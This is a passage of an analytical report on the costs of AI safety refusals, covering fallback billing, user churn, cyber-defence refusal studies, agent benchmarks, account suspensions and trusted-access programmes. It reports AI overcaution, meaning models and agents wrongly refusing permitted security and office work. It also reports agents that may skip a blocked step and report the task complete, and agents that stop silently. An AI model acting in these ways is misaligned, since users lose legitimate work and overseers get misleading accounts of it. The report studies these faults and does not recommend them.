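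| Before output, cybersecurity | $0.00 | $0.938 | $0.075 |
| Before output, biology | $0.03 | $0.968 | $0.105 |
| After 2,000 output tokens | $0.11 | $1.048 | $0.185 |

These totals exclude Opus's answer, which costs another 5 cents per 2,000 tokens. They also assume that the credit works for Fable 5.2 as it does for Fable 5.1, that both models divide the text into the same number of tokens, and that the retry starts the answer over. If Opus continues the unfinished answer instead, the firm pays about a cent for the extra 2,000 input tokens and may save up to 5 cents by not paying for the same text twice.

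The credit matters much more than the rule about which refusals are free, because it saves 86 cents per refusal, while the biology charge adds only 3 cents. Over 1,000 cybersecurity refusals, the firm would pay about $938 without the credit and $75 with it. If a programmer's day costs $800, a firm that spent a day writing its own code to claim the credit would need more than 900 refusals to recover the expense, so a small firm is better off with Anthropic's software kit.

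The biology charge is this low only because the conversation was already in the cache. If the agent had waited more than five minutes for the owner to approve something, the stored text would normally have expired, and the refused request would have had to store it again on Fable 5.2 for $1.50. Under AWS's rule, the developer would get no credit, because the request read nothing from the cache. At Anthropic's list prices, the refusal and the retry would together cost about $2.44.

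Staying on the weaker model can also cost more than using the stronger one. At this length, reading the conversation costs 4.5 cents more per turn on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.2. Opus's output is cheaper, but the firm breaks even only when an answer reaches 3,000 tokens, and many steps in a coding job are shorter. When Fable 5 launched, its cache reads cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's, so switching to Opus lowered the bill. Anthropic has since cut the price of cache reads on its Fable models, so switching no longer saves money in long conversations with short answers.

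### Costs that do not appear on the bill

These sums are small compared with what the shop pays for the agent's work, but the refusal can still harm the firm and its customer in other ways.

When the API automatically retries a blocked request with a fallback model, the customer waits through the refused attempt and sees nothing until the fallback model starts writing. An agent with several subagents may face this delay more than once in a single turn.

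A refusal also counts against the firm's rate limit, the number of requests or tokens that Anthropic allows it in a given time, even when the refusal is free. The retry counts against the fallback model's separate limit, and if that limit is exhausted, Anthropic skips the retry and returns the refusal. A firm that rarely uses Opus 4.8 might find on a busy day that its limit there is too low to retry all its refused requests.

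A refusal partway through an answer wastes work. If the firm shows answers as the model writes them, Opus can continue from the visible text, but it doesn't receive Fable's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the firm shows only complete answers, Anthropic discards the partial text and Opus starts over. The firm pays for the discarded text either way.

The answer may also be worse, and the benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give a rough idea of how much. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%. On average, then, the safeguards made almost no difference to this kind of work. But the models that handle the requests Fable refuses are both older than Opus 5.5, which scored only 58.7%. A customer whose request is blocked could therefore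 see a much larger drop in quality than the average suggests.

Anthropic pays the computing cost of the free refusals and, through the credit, most of the cost of moving a conversation to another model. The builder pays for programming, monitoring and spare capacity. The end user waits longer and gets a worse result.

### Delays at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI handled many of these requests differently for GPT-5.6, an earlier generation of its models. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an answer can pause while an automated system checks it. If the answer passes, the same model continues it. Otherwise, the user sees the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI warns that these checks can also make API requests take longer.

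Users who don't want to wait can retry with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't go through these checks. OpenAI says this control will never switch models silently. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and display a notice, unless the user turns the feature off.

Waiting preserves the quality of a harmless answer that passes the check, while Anthropic's fallback usually provides an answer sooner but from a weaker model. An agent that repairs code overnight can probably wait, but a customer service agent may lose the customer. The builder's software also has to allow for the pause. If it times out and resends the request, it may start another check and wait even longer.

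If an account sends many suspicious requests on cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from that account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests on unrelated subjects. The shop's refund repair could then slow down because of another customer's requests.

OpenAI's guidance on these checks doesn't cover billing, so builders can't use it to estimate the cost of a withheld answer or a retry on Luna. Under the guidance, a builder who wants to challenge repeated blocks on harmless requests has to send OpenAI's support team the exact message, the model, the time and time zone, a description of the task with sensitive details removed and, if available, the request ID. Users can also give an answer a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately lift the checks on an account.

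Google resells Claude through its cloud service, where Anthropic's rules on charging for refusals also apply. Since October 2026, customers there have been able to choose a version that Anthropic runs, which can retry refused requests automatically. Customers using the version that Google runs have to handle retries in their own software.

Confirmations in Google's own Computer Use tool cause a different kind of delay. The owner may need only a few seconds to approve the shop's one outstanding refund, but approving 200 one by one would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

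## How much business and work wrongful refusals destroy

A refused request usually adds a few cents to a platform builder's bill. The builder loses far more if the customer leaves or the work doesn't get done. Researchers have begun to measure lost customers and unfinished work, though often on models that providers have since replaced.

### Users who leave after a refusal

A platform builder cannot easily find out how many users it loses to refusals. People who run into refusals tend to ask for different things from people who don't, so simply comparing how many in each group leave is misleading. A proper experiment would turn refusals off for some users, but a builder that buys its model through an API cannot do this.

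Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used ordinary chat logs in place of the experiment. A chat model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. In one log, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with an identical request for an invented episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because chance largely determined which conversations met a refusal, the refusal probably caused any difference in what the users did next.

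To use the whole log and not just the duplicates, Kireyev estimated how likely the model was to refuse each opening message, given its meaning and its risk score from an automated moderation tool. He then estimated how likely the user was to send another message when the model's first reply was a refusal and when it was an answer. The analysis covers only messages with at least a slight risk score, since refusals are concentrated there.

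The logs come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They cover 15 models, four of which appear in two sets of conversations, for a total of 19 pairs of model and log. Thirteen pairs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who continued, by about 3 to 17 percentage points.

| Model | Log | Change in share who continued (points) | 95% confidence interval |
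|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, extra risky messages | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, extra risky messages | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, extra risky messages | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
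| GPT-4o | WildChat, extra risky messages | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

Many people stop after one answer even without a refusal, so these losses are larger when measured against only the users who would otherwise have continued. Kireyev's figures imply that refusals in these seven pairs drove off between a quarter and a half of those users.

The other six pairs showed no clear effect. They include GPT-4o mini in both of its logs, GPT-4.1 mini, and a version of Llama without safety training. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was a gain of 8.2 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2. After that model refused, 41% of users' next messages were blank, which made it try again and often produce the content it had just refused.

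Users who continue after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Across all 13 pairs, 58% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the safeguards. The estimates therefore probably understate how many users were unhappy.

For a general chat service, the total loss may still be small. In WildChat's general traffic, GPT-4o refused 540 of the risky opening messages in a set of 14,848 conversations. A loss of 7.6 points on those refusals is about 41 conversations that ended early, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000. A service whose users meet refusals more often would lose more, but its builder can't assume the same 7.6-point loss, because the loss for the same version of GPT-4o was 2.9 points with another set of users.

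Kireyev's results have other limits. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, and none involves a current frontier model. They took place on free sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, who may react differently from paying customers. The study measures only the next message, not cancelled subscriptions. It also counts every refusal, justified or not, so some of the lost users were people the provider meant to turn away.

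### Security work that models declined

For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned contest, so nearly any refusal was wrongful.

The study covered three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Together they refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the job:

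- System hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer: 43.8%
- Malware analysis: 34.3%
- Vulnerability assessment: 22.7%
- Incident response: 18.9%
- Log analysis: none

Models refused requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them (30.5% against 11.2%). But they were responding to more than individual words. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals well from a request's overall meaning, but little better than chance from the presence of offensive terms and claims of authorization. A defender who avoids the word "exploit" may still get a refusal, because the work itself resembles an attack.

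The models refused 21.8% of defenders' requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the rest. Mentioning authorization seems to have made refusal more likely, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed these statements and tried the same tasks again. People may also mention authorization mainly when a job is sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. The models refused 50% of requests that combined offensive terms with a claim of authorization, the highest rate of all.

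Attackers make such claims too, which is a good reason to distrust them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites research in which agents accepted harmful requests presented as legitimate security testing. The review recommends proof of a user's role that comes from an independent issuer, expires after a set time and leaves a record. Trusted access programmes come closer to this than a statement in a prompt does.

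The finding matters to platform builders because they often describe an agent's role and permissions in its system prompt. If the five-person firm had told its agent that the bicycle shop had authorized a security check, the firm might have received more refusals from these models.

Current refusal rates may be quite different. All three models date from 2024, before Anthropic introduced the wide safety margins of its Fable models and before it let any user of Opus 5 search source code for weaknesses. The researchers also counted vague, generic answers as refusals and identified them by matching text patterns. The 43.8% figure is good evidence that defensive work triggers wrongful refusals, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a firm would encounter them today.

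### Why long tasks are more exposed

A student who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask for help. Campbell and colleagues warn that the agent could skip the blocked step and report the task as complete, leaving a system exposed.

An agent also gives the safeguards many more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a probability p of a wrongful refusal, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in n steps is:

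1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 0.1% per step, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

| Wrongful refusals per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The rate of 0.1% is an assumption, but a plausible one for coding. *SkillShield* (2026), which presents a set of security instructions for coding agents, gave six models 731 harmless programming tasks. With five existing defences, the models refused none of the tasks on safety grounds. With the instructions that SkillShield writes in advance, they refused between 0.11% and 0.14% on average. Instructions that SkillShield derives from past failures raised the rate to 16.3% in the worst case. These figures cover only the first response to each task, not each step of a long job, and they exclude the separate classifiers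 that providers run.

The steps of a real task are not independent either, because the classifier rereads the whole conversation with every request. If the shop's agent opens a log of past attacks at step 40, the classifier reads it again at step 41. One file that triggers the classifier can therefore cause repeated refusals, while a task that never opens such a file may finish without any.

This clustering changes who bears the loss. At a refusal rate of 0.1% per step, 500-step tasks average half a refusal each. If the refusals always came in runs of ten, only 5% of tasks would meet any, but those tasks would be much harder to rescue. The average builder would lose less than the formula suggests, while a builder whose customers mostly ask for security checks would lose more.

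The rate may also rise during a task, because a longer conversation contains more material that could trigger a classifier. For a builder, the share of tasks that a refusal interrupts is more useful than a rate per request. Anthropic's per-session estimate for the Fable 5 launch is closer to this measure, although it included justified blocks.

### Harmless tasks that agents decline

When an agent fails at a permitted task, it may have been too cautious or not capable enough. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by using four versions of each task, all with the same tools and workflow: one that is ordinary and permitted, one that looks risky but is permitted, one that looks routine but is forbidden, and one that is openly harmful.

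GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 99.9% and completed 40.4%. Opus 4.8 is the fallback for Fable 5.2's cybersecurity refusals, so a customer's harmless request that Fable declines may go to a model that also tends to refuse such requests.

A comparison between two versions of one open model suggests that caution caused most of these failures. The standard Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, while a version with its safety training removed completed 90.2%. However, the modified version's success rate at blocking the disguised forbidden actions was 66.4%, compared with 97.4% for the standard version.

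Some of this lost work is avoidable. Yang and colleagues trained a small additional model to check an agent's reasoning before each action and correct it when needed. With this checker, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking permitted tasks and still blocked 99.5% of the disguised forbidden ones, but its safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Across ten systems, the checker raised completion by an average of 18.2 points and the blocking of disguised forbidden actions by 5.4.

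The platform builder's own software also affects how much work is lost to refusals. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the permitted tasks that looked risky when it ran inside OpenClaw, an agent framework that pushes the model to keep working until the job is done. A builder can therefore recover some of that work without waiting for the provider to change its policy.

Yang and colleagues designed their tasks to look suspicious, so agents should wrongly refuse much less often in everyday work. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates in simulated office and software jobs, though these also involved sensitive data and permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused or restricted 7% of permitted jobs, and Claude Opus 4.6 17%. The jobs averaged 14.7 turns, so if turns were independent, 7% would correspond to roughly 0.5% per turn, five times the rate assumed above.

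The same tests show that a model can be both too strict and too lax. Mistral Large 3 wrongly refused 33% of permitted jobs and carried out forbidden actions in 58% of the cases where it should have declined. Customers of such a model lose work without getting much protection.

One refusal may also lead to others. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, placed examples of harmful requests and short refusals in the conversation history of open models. The models then refused some legitimate tasks too and became worse at using their tools. These examples were justified refusals inserted by the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show that a wrongful refusal in real use has the same effect. Still, the result gives builders a reason to remove a refused exchange from the history before the agent continues.

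### What correct refusals are worth

Wrongful refusals destroy work, but agents also do damage when they fail to refuse harmful requests. Models fail to refuse more often when they use tools than when they chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in both settings. Their refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when they had tools and an instruction to use them. The gap is smaller in commercial models. In image tests reported in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them.

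Stopping can also protect an honest customer from an agent's mistakes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task but refuse or ask a question in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as an ambiguous instruction, conflicting records or a failed tool.

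The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models went ahead properly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have, and stopped properly in 59.1% of the cases where they should have, so too little caution was the more common fault in this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting.

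Some of the mistakes would have been expensive. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had encountered it.

The formula for the blocking threshold gives a rough idea of when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose the agent is about to pay the shop's refund. Interrupting the owner costs $5 of her time, and a mistaken payment would cost $500, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1% (5/505). Both costs fall on the shop, so its owner has good reason to want some caution, but much less reason to want a safeguard that delays her repairs to protect strangers.

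Stopping is also less useful if the agent doesn't tell the user. In 17.8% of the cases where the agents Liu and colleagues tested should have stopped, they took no harmful action but never clearly said they had declined. The shop would avoid a bad payment, but its owner might not learn that the job was unfinished.

### Losses that nobody has measured

No study has yet estimated the cost of wrongful refusals. Kireyev cites research by Li and colleagues (2020) on a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of lasting departures came after a single failure to make progress. But those failures were not safety refusals, and they did not necessarily cause the departures. Nobody has published a similar figure for cancelled AI subscriptions or for the value of agent tasks that refusals left unfinished.

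Part of the problem is that the provider counts the blocked requests, while the platform builder may know what the jobs were worth. An honest count of wrongful refusals would also need someone outside the provider to examine a sample of those requests, which customers may not want strangers to read.

A builder could apply Kireyev's method to its own logs for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. The method works only if the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses the same kind of request. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky messages, so predictably that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate. A separate classifier that gives the same text the same score every time would leave even less variation to study, so the cost of the strictest safeguards may be the hardest to measure.

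The effects on outsiders are even harder to count. Researchers have not established how many break-ins succeeded because a defender could not get help, or how many were prevented because a model refused to help an attacker. Without both numbers, nobody can say whether a given safety margin prevents more harm than it causes.

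## Penalties and access rules that reach a platform's customers

Unlike a refusal, which stops one request, a suspension stops everything an organisation sends, including requests from customers who did nothing wrong. Platform builders are especially exposed because all their customers' requests reach the provider through the builder's account. If the five-person firm had built its coding agent on OpenAI's models, OpenAI could not tell the bicycle shop's owner from the thief unless the firm gave it a way to do so.

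### From a warning to a suspension

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it added checks to its API that grade requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly get high risk grades, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. The organisation then has a limited time, usually seven days, to stop the requests. If they continue after that, OpenAI ends the whole organisation's access to the model.

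The firm would have to use its own logs to identify the customer sending the requests, and remove that customer within the week. If it had not recorded which customer sent each request, it might be unable to do this, and the shop would lose its agent because of an unrelated customer's requests.

The rules for cybersecurity differ slightly. For models it rates High or Critical for cyber risk, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access while it reviews suspicious activity, and a customer who needs access back in less than seven days has to contact support. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers it doesn't store, presumably because it has no conversations to examine later.

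A penalty on the whole organisation becomes more likely as a platform gains customers. If one customer in 1,000 misuses the agent badly enough to trigger the penalty, a platform with 300 customers has a 26% chance of having at least one such customer, and a platform with 3,000 has a 95% chance.

Providers also suspend organisations by mistake. On April 17, 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), staff relied on Claude for their daily work, the suspension email cited no specific rule, and the only way to appeal was a Google Form. Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours, by which time an executive had complained on X. NDTV reports that the suspension was a false positive.

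Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the publicity helped, but other users complained that they had submitted the same form for months without success. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) treats the case as a warning about relying on a single provider. Belo used these accounts for its own staff, but a platform builder in its position would also have lost the service it sells.

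### Penalising one user instead of the whole platform

A safety identifier is a code that lets the provider see which end user a request comes from, without naming the person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises builders to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which means converting it into a string of characters that doesn't display the original. The builder sends the same code with every request from that user. For visitors who haven't logged in, the builder can send a session code instead.

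OpenAI can then aim its penalties at individual users. It may first hold back a user's answers until a check has finished. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks the user's identifier from its models altogether. In cybersecurity cases, after human review and warnings, it can temporarily suspend one user without cutting off others on the platform.

If the coding firm has 300 customers who each pay $50 a month, suspending the whole firm for a week interrupts about $3,500 worth of subscriptions, while suspending one customer interrupts about $12 worth. Some of the 300 would probably also cancel after losing a week's service, which would widen the difference.

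The narrower penalty, blocking a single user, can be harsher for that user. OpenAI may currently impose such blocks for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and it warns builders that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If it misjudged a chemistry student who uses a tutoring app, she would lose the app's OpenAI features indefinitely unless the app's builder gave her a new identifier. But OpenAI also tells builders to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so a builder that helped her this way could put its own access at risk.

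Appeals are easier for organisations than for their customers. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures, and has a form for account holders who cannot find the email. They must give their account details and explain why they think the decision was wrong, and a review doesn't guarantee that they will get the account back. The tutoring app's student has no OpenAI API account, so the builder would have to appeal for her.

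*Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a complaint posted on OpenAI's developer forum after shut-offs that came without any dialogue, objects to the whole approach. Under its proposal, the model would refuse the user's request and the company would leave the developer alone. But an attacker can easily reword a refused request and try again. Some penalty for repeated attempts makes sense, and identifiers let the provider impose it on the person making the attempts.

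### What the builder has to set up

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but doesn't require them. A builder that leaves them out saves some programming but risks a suspension that affects all its customers.

To use user identifiers well, a builder needs to know who its users are. OpenAI suggests making people register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further. Without such checks, a blocked user can get a new identifier by opening an account with a new email address, so the block may last only minutes. But each extra step will put off some honest customers.

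The builder also has to send the code with every request, because OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions. An agent that writes text, draws images and speaks has to send the same code separately for each task. If one part leaves it out, OpenAI can attribute those requests only to the builder.

The builder also has to handle notices. OpenAI's *Safety* describes an interface through which the builder's software can retrieve a case that gives the identifier, the type of notice (a warning or a deactivation) and sometimes a reason. Without a reason, the builder may have to tell a paying customer that she has lost access and be unable to explain why. The same interface provides alerts about agents that may have unintentionally transferred, opened or destroyed data. An alert can record that OpenAI registered a block on the request, but this doesn't confirm that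 the agent stopped, so the builder still needs its own way to halt it.

Gateways, which give builders one connection to the models of many providers, take over part of this work. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the builder sets one code, which Vercel translates into each provider's field. OpenAI and Meta receive it as a safety identifier and Anthropic as a user ID, including when a cloud reseller such as Amazon Bedrock supplies the model. If a request falls back to another model or provider, the code goes with it.

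The five-person firm could therefore use one code for each customer even if it switched between Claude and GPT. It would still have to handle log-ins, notices and repeat offenders itself. Vercel limits the code to 64 characters. One of its request formats cuts off longer codes, so two customers whose codes differ only after that point could end up sharing one.

### Proving who the customer is

Providers can use identifiers to recognize repeat requests from the same person, but not to find out whether that person is a nurse, a security engineer or a thief, so they have begun to ask for documents.

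OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes it as a way to unlock advanced models with a government-issued ID. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and some products require both. The business check compares the organisation's name, address and registration with official records. The identity check requires an original, physical ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. Each person can pass the identity check for only one account or organisation, which may be awkward for a freelancer who runs several small products. OpenAI won't override a result manually or explain it in detail, but an organisation that fails keeps the access it already had.

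Trusted access programmes go further, and give vetted customers fewer refusals in return. OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now runs it as Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the current tiers, Blue and Red, to August 10. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers of its scheme.

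| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs | Identity or business check |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorized attacks on one's own systems, research into weaknesses | Separate approval, single sign-on |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Identity or business check; organisations must replace API keys every week |
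| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Proof of expertise, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and the like | Review with the US government, at most 25 users |

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device used to log in. OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. Companies go through a business check by Persona, an identity-verification firm, and then a review by OpenAI, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

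Approved applicants may also get less than they expect. The Daybreak Blue tier reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Reduced refusals on Astra require the Red tier, which individuals cannot apply for, so an independent researcher has to choose between Astra and a model that refuses less. In both tiers, an administrator has to turn on the reduced refusals, and the models still refuse some requests.

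Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### What happens to the customer's data

A provider that relaxes its safeguards for a customer usually wants to see how the customer uses the model. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit access to its more permissive models where it has little visibility into their use, as with customers who have zero data retention or who reach the models through other companies' platforms.

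Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which a company has to request separately. Projects with zero retention that use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

Anthropic has relaxed its data-retention rule for the programme. Its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic still requires members to let it keep data, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can now use the programme without retention for internal work. It also plans a service that would let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control.

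The five-person firm buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which doesn't yet support human review of the requests that Anthropic's systems flag, so for now only organisations with a retention exemption can join the programme there. The firm could move to Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that offers all three tiers, but it would have to adapt its software and accept data retention.

### Why builders cannot simply pass the access on

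If the firm passed verification, its programmers would get fewer refusals when they checked the agent's code for weaknesses, but the bicycle shop's owner would get as many as before. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a customer's own authorized security work and forbids members to resell it, embed it in a product or extend it to outside users. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the identity check by subscribing to a product whose builder had passed it.

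OpenAI makes an exception through its partner programme. Since August, approved partners have been able to use Blue or Red in their security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Customers get the results, but only the partner has access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a partner can either build the model into a product with narrow tasks and selected outputs, or have its trained staff operate the model and deliver the finished work.

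CrowdStrike, for instance, uses OpenAI's cyber models to assess risks in its customers' cloud systems and suggest repairs. The programme also includes other large companies, such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, and some specialist firms. Anyone in the field can express interest, but OpenAI doesn't promise a place or a date.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Once an organisation has joined its programme, it can apply to serve customers in one of two ways:

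- In a managed service, the organisation's staff use Claude and review the results before the customer sees them.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool but cannot direct the model or read its raw output. This is open only to organisations with Defense Access, and Anthropic must be able to keep the data.

Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. The bicycle shop's owner types her own instructions to the agent, so the firm can't yet apply for its present product.

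The firm could add a button that runs a fixed security check and returns only a finished report. If Anthropic approved it as a constrained product, the owner could find out whether anyone can forge a refund, but she couldn't ask the agent to investigate further. The managed service would be more flexible but much more expensive. If a programmer costs $800 for an eight-hour day, one hour of review adds $100 to a check that might otherwise cost a few dollars. Each service or product needs its own approval, and the target for approval is about a week.

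On some platforms that run on Claude, customers can apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access themselves, instead of the builder, by asking for an enrolment link and completing verification. This would suit a company with its own security team, but few shop owners would apply just to have one refund form checked.

### Fewer refusals for some, more work for others

The blocking threshold formula shows why these programmes are appealing. Under the costs assumed earlier, a provider should block a request when the chance of harm is above about 0.05%. Suppose a certain type of question is harmful 0.1% of the time when it comes from the general public and 0.001% of the time when it comes from verified security teams. The provider should then block the question from the public and answer it for the teams. Without the identity check, it would have to treat both groups the same way.

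Verification can be quick. One researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), ran into Claude's safeguards in the morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon. OpenAI wants to automate such decisions using objective criteria, so that small defenders can get access as well as large ones. By April 2026 it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

Much of the work of applying for Red Team Access is the same whatever the size of the firm. A penetration-testing firm can support its application with a single proof of expertise, such as an established accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public list of known software weaknesses. A small firm with none of the accepted proofs must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and produce a recent report, contract or client reference. In a firm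 of five, two testers are 40% of the staff. Applicants also need background checks and company-controlled devices, which large companies often already have.

The burden is even heavier in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations, which have to name someone to watch for misuse by insiders and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. They also agree to cover certain claims against OpenAI if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. A university scientist who pays for a personal account cannot easily meet these conditions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a diabetes researcher complains of extra checks on every turn of a conversation. The discussion also includes a complaint that OpenAI neglects small laboratories.

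Foreign firms can fail an identity check before anyone considers their work. In the forum post *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer guesses that OpenAI's system rejected a Chinese-language ID because the account profile was in English, and reports being locked out with no chance to submit a passport. Forum posts like this cannot show how common such failures are. Builders also have to watch where their customers are, because OpenAI may suspend an account that offers access outside its supported countries.

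American firms with foreign staff faced a similar task in June, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every tool that could call the two models, check whether foreign employees or contractors had access to them, and record when they cut off that access. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, which made some of this work unnecessary, but companies still had to reroute their software.

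Verified users can lose their access too. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individual members from Daybreak Blue. It apologised, but told them to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. As recently as August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. It now offers some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still cannot change the result.

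Some users would rather not apply for access at all. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Claude found a simple flaw in his product and Anthropic's safeguards then blocked the repair. He objected to waiting several days, handing over his ID and giving up any exemption from data retention. Some of his objections overstate the burden, given the two-day target for Defense Access and the exemption for internal use. Still, he would have had to submit an application with a passport to get help with a one-line repair. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, through a European host, and it confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

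An attacker could have used the same model to find that flaw, so the safeguard delayed a defender and probably protected nobody. Identity checks are easier to justify for attacks that only the strongest models can carry out, because a criminal who fails the check cannot get the same help elsewhere.

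## Costs to the publishers of APIs and websites that agents use

The publisher of an API or a website can lose an order when an agent stops at its checkout, even if the publisher has no account with any model provider. The loss depends on the model provider's rules and the platform builder's software. Agents that are not cautious enough also harm publishers, and Amazon has sued to keep an agent out of its store.

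### How a provider's rules affect publishers

Any publisher that sells something is likely to have agents pause for the user's confirmation before buying. Google's Computer Use tool can require the end user's approval before a payment, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked before purchases when it launched in July 2025. If the user is busy, the order waits, and she may change her mind before she answers. Confirming a deletion costs the publisher much less. A file-storage company loses no sale when a deletion is delayed, and it avoids a support request if the user notices that the agent picked the wrong folder.

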